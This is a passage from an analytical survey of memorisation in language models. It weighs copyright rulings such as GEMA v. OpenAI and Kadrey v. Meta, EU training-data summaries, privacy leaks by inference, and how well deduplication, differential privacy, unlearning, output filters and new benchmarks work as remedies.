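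The judgment also records as fact that researchers can tell from a model's probabilities whether an output contains memorised text, even without the training data. The experiments on matched texts do not support this for material that appeared once or twice in a corpus. It is more plausible for hit songs, whose lyrics appear on many websites.

According to LG München I, it is enough that the work is in the parameters and that someone can make it perceptible indirectly, so nobody has to locate a separate record of the song inside the model. This reasoning fits text that simple prompts can extract. It is less clear how it applies to the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that a model has memorised by a statistical measure but would not output in any realistic number of attempts.

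The type of prompt also matters for liability. The judges held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's output because it controls the system, but said that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. Evidence from 800-token prompts or detailed plot summaries could therefore show what a model has memorised without showing that the operator is liable for the output.

German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, this exception covers the copies a developer makes when assembling training data, but not training the model itself. A developer may therefore collect a text lawfully and still infringe copyright if the model memorises it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages.

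OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The law firm HLC's case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly. They found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model and offering the model, and also through its outputs. The decision on memorisation contradicts a British ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI. The Suno judgment was not yet final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site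 laut.de.

Two US judges decided cases about books in June 2025 on different evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, but still ruled that training was fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had. He did not excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded for a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

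In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later. Meta's expert had used prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data and got no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Lemley and Cooper likewise failed to extract Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The decision bound only the thirteen authors who had sued. J. K. Rowling could have brought very different evidence, since Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of her first Harry Potter book.

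None of these claimants needed a membership test, because company records or undisputed facts had already established what was in the training data. The parties argued instead about how the developer obtained the works, what the model retained and what it output. Bartz depended on how the developer acquired the books, so even perfect proof of memorisation would have added little to the settlement, whereas memorisation decided the Munich case. A rights holder therefore has to know which court will hear a claim before choosing what to measure.

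### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, they have to name the main public datasets, describe other sources such as user data, and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

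A list of domains changes the prior probability that a model trained on a particular article, but it cannot prove that it did, because the crawler may have collected only part of the site and a filter may have removed the page. If a newspaper finds its domain on the list and raises its prior from 10% to 50%, the highest tolerable false-positive rate in the example above rises from 0.42% to 3.8%. The list is less useful to the author of a small blog, because most small sites fall outside the top 10%.

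The summary is least useful to evaluators. The names of public datasets may point to known leaks, but a website that reprints exam questions is unlikely to appear under a recognisable name. The template also does not require developers to report overlap with benchmarks.

### Harms without exposure

The survey's formula assigns exposure to texts, but a model can also reveal facts that no training text states. For example, Wei and colleagues inserted the Hubble chat logs, with their invented usernames, into the corpus but left out the personality descriptions that the chats were written to fit. A model could therefore link a username to a personality only through what the chats implied.

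As reported earlier, the larger model could still match a description to the right username more often than chance. The effect is modest, but the usual definitions don't cover this kind of leak. The survey's formula counts the chats as exposed but not the description. The entity rule doesn't cover the leak either, because the description was never among the entities in the text. Filtering out explicit statements about someone's personality would not have prevented the leak, because the corpus contained none.

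A model can also infer personal details from text in the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024), which the EDPB cites, gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to infer traits such as the writer's location, income and sex. The models were right on the first guess up to 85% of the time. They did not need to have seen the comments in training, because the user supplied them. Removing every personal detail from the training data would not prevent this, because the model needs only general knowledge of how people in different places and jobs write.

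Mireshghallah and Li (2025) build a wider argument on such cases in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning and found that memorisation receives far more attention than it deserves. They consider the collection of user data, leaks from a model's context and the actions of AI agents more pressing. This is a convincing criticism of research priorities, but memorisation can still cause harm. An outsider can infer someone's probable income from their comments, but not their identification number, so a model that reveals the number must have retained it from somewhere.

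Copyright has a similar gap. In the Kadrey ruling, Judge Chhabria suggested that machine-written books could flood the market and reduce human authors' sales, even if the model reproduces none of their sentences. He thought this was a stronger argument than the claim that the model recites their work, but the plaintiffs had offered little evidence for it.

A chatbot can also copy an article it has just retrieved from the web. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Chambers reports that a Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice about reproduction and the exception for text and data mining. Digital Policy Alert reports that by early November 2026 an Advocate General had advised that retrieving press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights. The Court usually considers such an opinion but need not follow it, and it has not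 yet ruled. The publisher could win even if a search of the training corpus found none of these articles.

### What each remedy helps with

Several remedies reduce how much training text a model retains, so they reduce more than one kind of harm. Their limits differ because people concerned with evaluation, privacy and copyright care about different consequences.

| Remedy | Inflated scores | Privacy | Copyright |
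|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Some help, but one copy remains | Less recitation; facts repeated on different pages remain | Less reproducible text; the works are still copied |
| Dilution | Helps, least for the largest models | Weaker trace per text, but more people may be in the corpus | Weaker trace per text, but more works may be in the corpus |
| Early placement | Deleting the questions is better | Helps if later training overwrites the trace | Helps against recitation only |
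| Differential privacy | Limits the effect of a single copy | Strongest guarantee for a fact in one text | Little help for widely copied works |
| Unlearning | Could make the score too low | Removes the target and harms similar texts | Removes the target and harms similar texts |
| New or private benchmarks | Most direct remedy | No help | No help |
| Output filters | No help | Help with chatbots, not with released weights | Help with output, not with a copy in the weights |

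How much of a text a model retains depends largely on how many copies are in the training data, so deleting repeated text protects both novels and personal details. But deduplication misses a phone number that appears on forty different pages, because the pages are not duplicates. It also keeps one copy of each text, and even one copy of a benchmark question can compromise an evaluation. Developers therefore have to search for test questions separately and remove every copy.

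Hubble's results favour diluting each text in a larger corpus, but the GDPR requires developers to use no more personal data than they need, and the EDPB asks authorities to check how developers have limited it. If a web corpus grows from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, the model memorises each page less, but the corpus includes the pages of many more people. Adding text that contains few personal details would avoid this conflict. Rights holders face the same trade-off, since a model trained on five times as many books may recite each one less, but its developer has copied more of them.

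Placing sensitive data early in training requires the developer to know which data is sensitive. A developer who can identify test questions or leaked passwords would do better to delete them. The method makes more sense for material that a model should learn from without reproducing verbatim, such as news articles or court records. It depends on the learning rate staying high enough for later text to overwrite what the model memorised. It does not change the legal status of copies the developer has already made.

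### Differential privacy and its unit

Differential privacy is the only method here that has a mathematical guarantee, and the EDPB singles it out among training methods. In the usual form, the developer limits how far each text can move the weights in an update and then adds random noise. Yeom and colleagues proved that membership advantage is then at most e^ε − 1.

However, the guarantee covers one training text, and for k copies the parameter grows to kε. If ε is 0.1, eight copies raise the limit from 0.105 to e^0.8 − 1 = 1.23. A limit of 1.23 has no effect because the advantage can never exceed 1, so the training data has to be deduplicated first. Even then, the guarantee for any single article does not cover a fact about a person that appears in many different articles, or a famous paragraph that hundreds of sites quote in different contexts.

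The noise also makes the model worse, and Tong and colleagues conclude that the method still does not reliably protect rare or sensitive personal information. It is of little use to evaluators, because a single copy of a test question in a large corpus usually adds little to the score, and the guarantee weakens when a question is repeated many times.

### Hubble's unlearning test

Unlearning tries to remove particular texts from a finished model without retraining it. Tong and colleagues say it would ideally be the "ultimate solution", and it would suit a person who asks for erasure or a developer under a court order. Testing it properly requires knowing how the model would behave if it had never trained on the text. Hubble makes this possible by providing matching models trained without the text.

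Wei and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took passages from little-read books and invented biographies that had been in the corpus 256 times, and marked half of them for removal. The other half, from the same sources, was supposed to stay. A third group consisted of similar texts that had never been in the corpus. A perfect removal method would bring the model down to its twin's level on the marked texts and change nothing on the other two groups.

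The researchers tried three methods, with a range of settings for each:

- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning pushes the model's internal activations on the marked texts towards a random direction.
- Representation Rerouting makes those activations as different as possible from what they were.
- Saturation-Importance trains the model against the marked texts and gives some tokens more weight than others.

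The study measured the log-likelihood of the book passages and, for the biographies, how often the model picked the right ending. The model was trained on general Wikipedia text while the marked texts were being removed, to preserve its other abilities.

No method reached the target. All three weakened the model's memory of the marked texts, but they also weakened its memory of the texts meant to stay and its performance on texts it had never trained on. Saturation-Importance came closest. Replacing the Wikipedia text with the texts meant to stay did not change the general pattern, and the other two methods then did worse. The researchers conclude that current methods still erase knowledge of a whole kind of text, not just the selected items.

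The test covered only three methods and only texts with 256 copies, which are probably among the hardest to remove cleanly. Damage to neighbouring texts harms the developer and users, who get a model that retains less about biographies or old books in general. People whose biographies are accidentally removed lose nothing, and neither do most authors.

The same side effect would bias an evaluator's result. If a method removed the answers to leaked mathematics questions and also damaged the model's ability to solve similar ones, the model would score lower than one that had never seen the leaked questions. Hubble's unlearning test did not include benchmark questions, so the size of this error is unknown.

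Unlearning is also hard to verify. If a method pushes the likelihood of a text far below what the twin gives it, an auditor could take the unnatural drop as a sign that the developer had removed the text. A court that orders a company to stop storing a song in its model would need a standard for success. The obvious one is a comparison with the twin, but commercial developers do not have a twin.

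### Filters and new benchmarks

Output filters block text that matches protected material before it reaches the user, but they don't change the model. They were enough to keep infringing output out of the Bartz case. In the Munich case, a filter would have addressed the claims about output but not the copy in the weights. The EDPB similarly notes that, for personal data, such measures may lower the risk from queries without affecting extraction by someone who has the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

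Filters based on exact matches also miss altered text. Ippolito and colleagues, cited by Satvaty and colleagues, found that counting close imitations along with exact copies could double the measured amount of memorisation. A filter that checks answers against the training data and cuts off matches may even create a new leak by revealing to the user that a passage was in the corpus, which most membership tests could not establish.

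Evaluators can write new questions, a remedy that copyright holders and people with exposed personal data lack. Tong and colleagues describe benchmarks that their makers update regularly, automated systems that build tests from recent material, and private or encrypted test sets. Authors cannot replace a published novel in this way, and most people cannot change their name or date of birth.

When a benchmark's questions are replaced, new scores are hard to compare with old ones unless someone measures the difference in difficulty, for example by running the same reference models on both versions. Keeping the questions private protects them but prevents other researchers from checking the results. Private questions can also leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the company that trains it. One proposal is to run the evaluation inside secure hardware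 that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.
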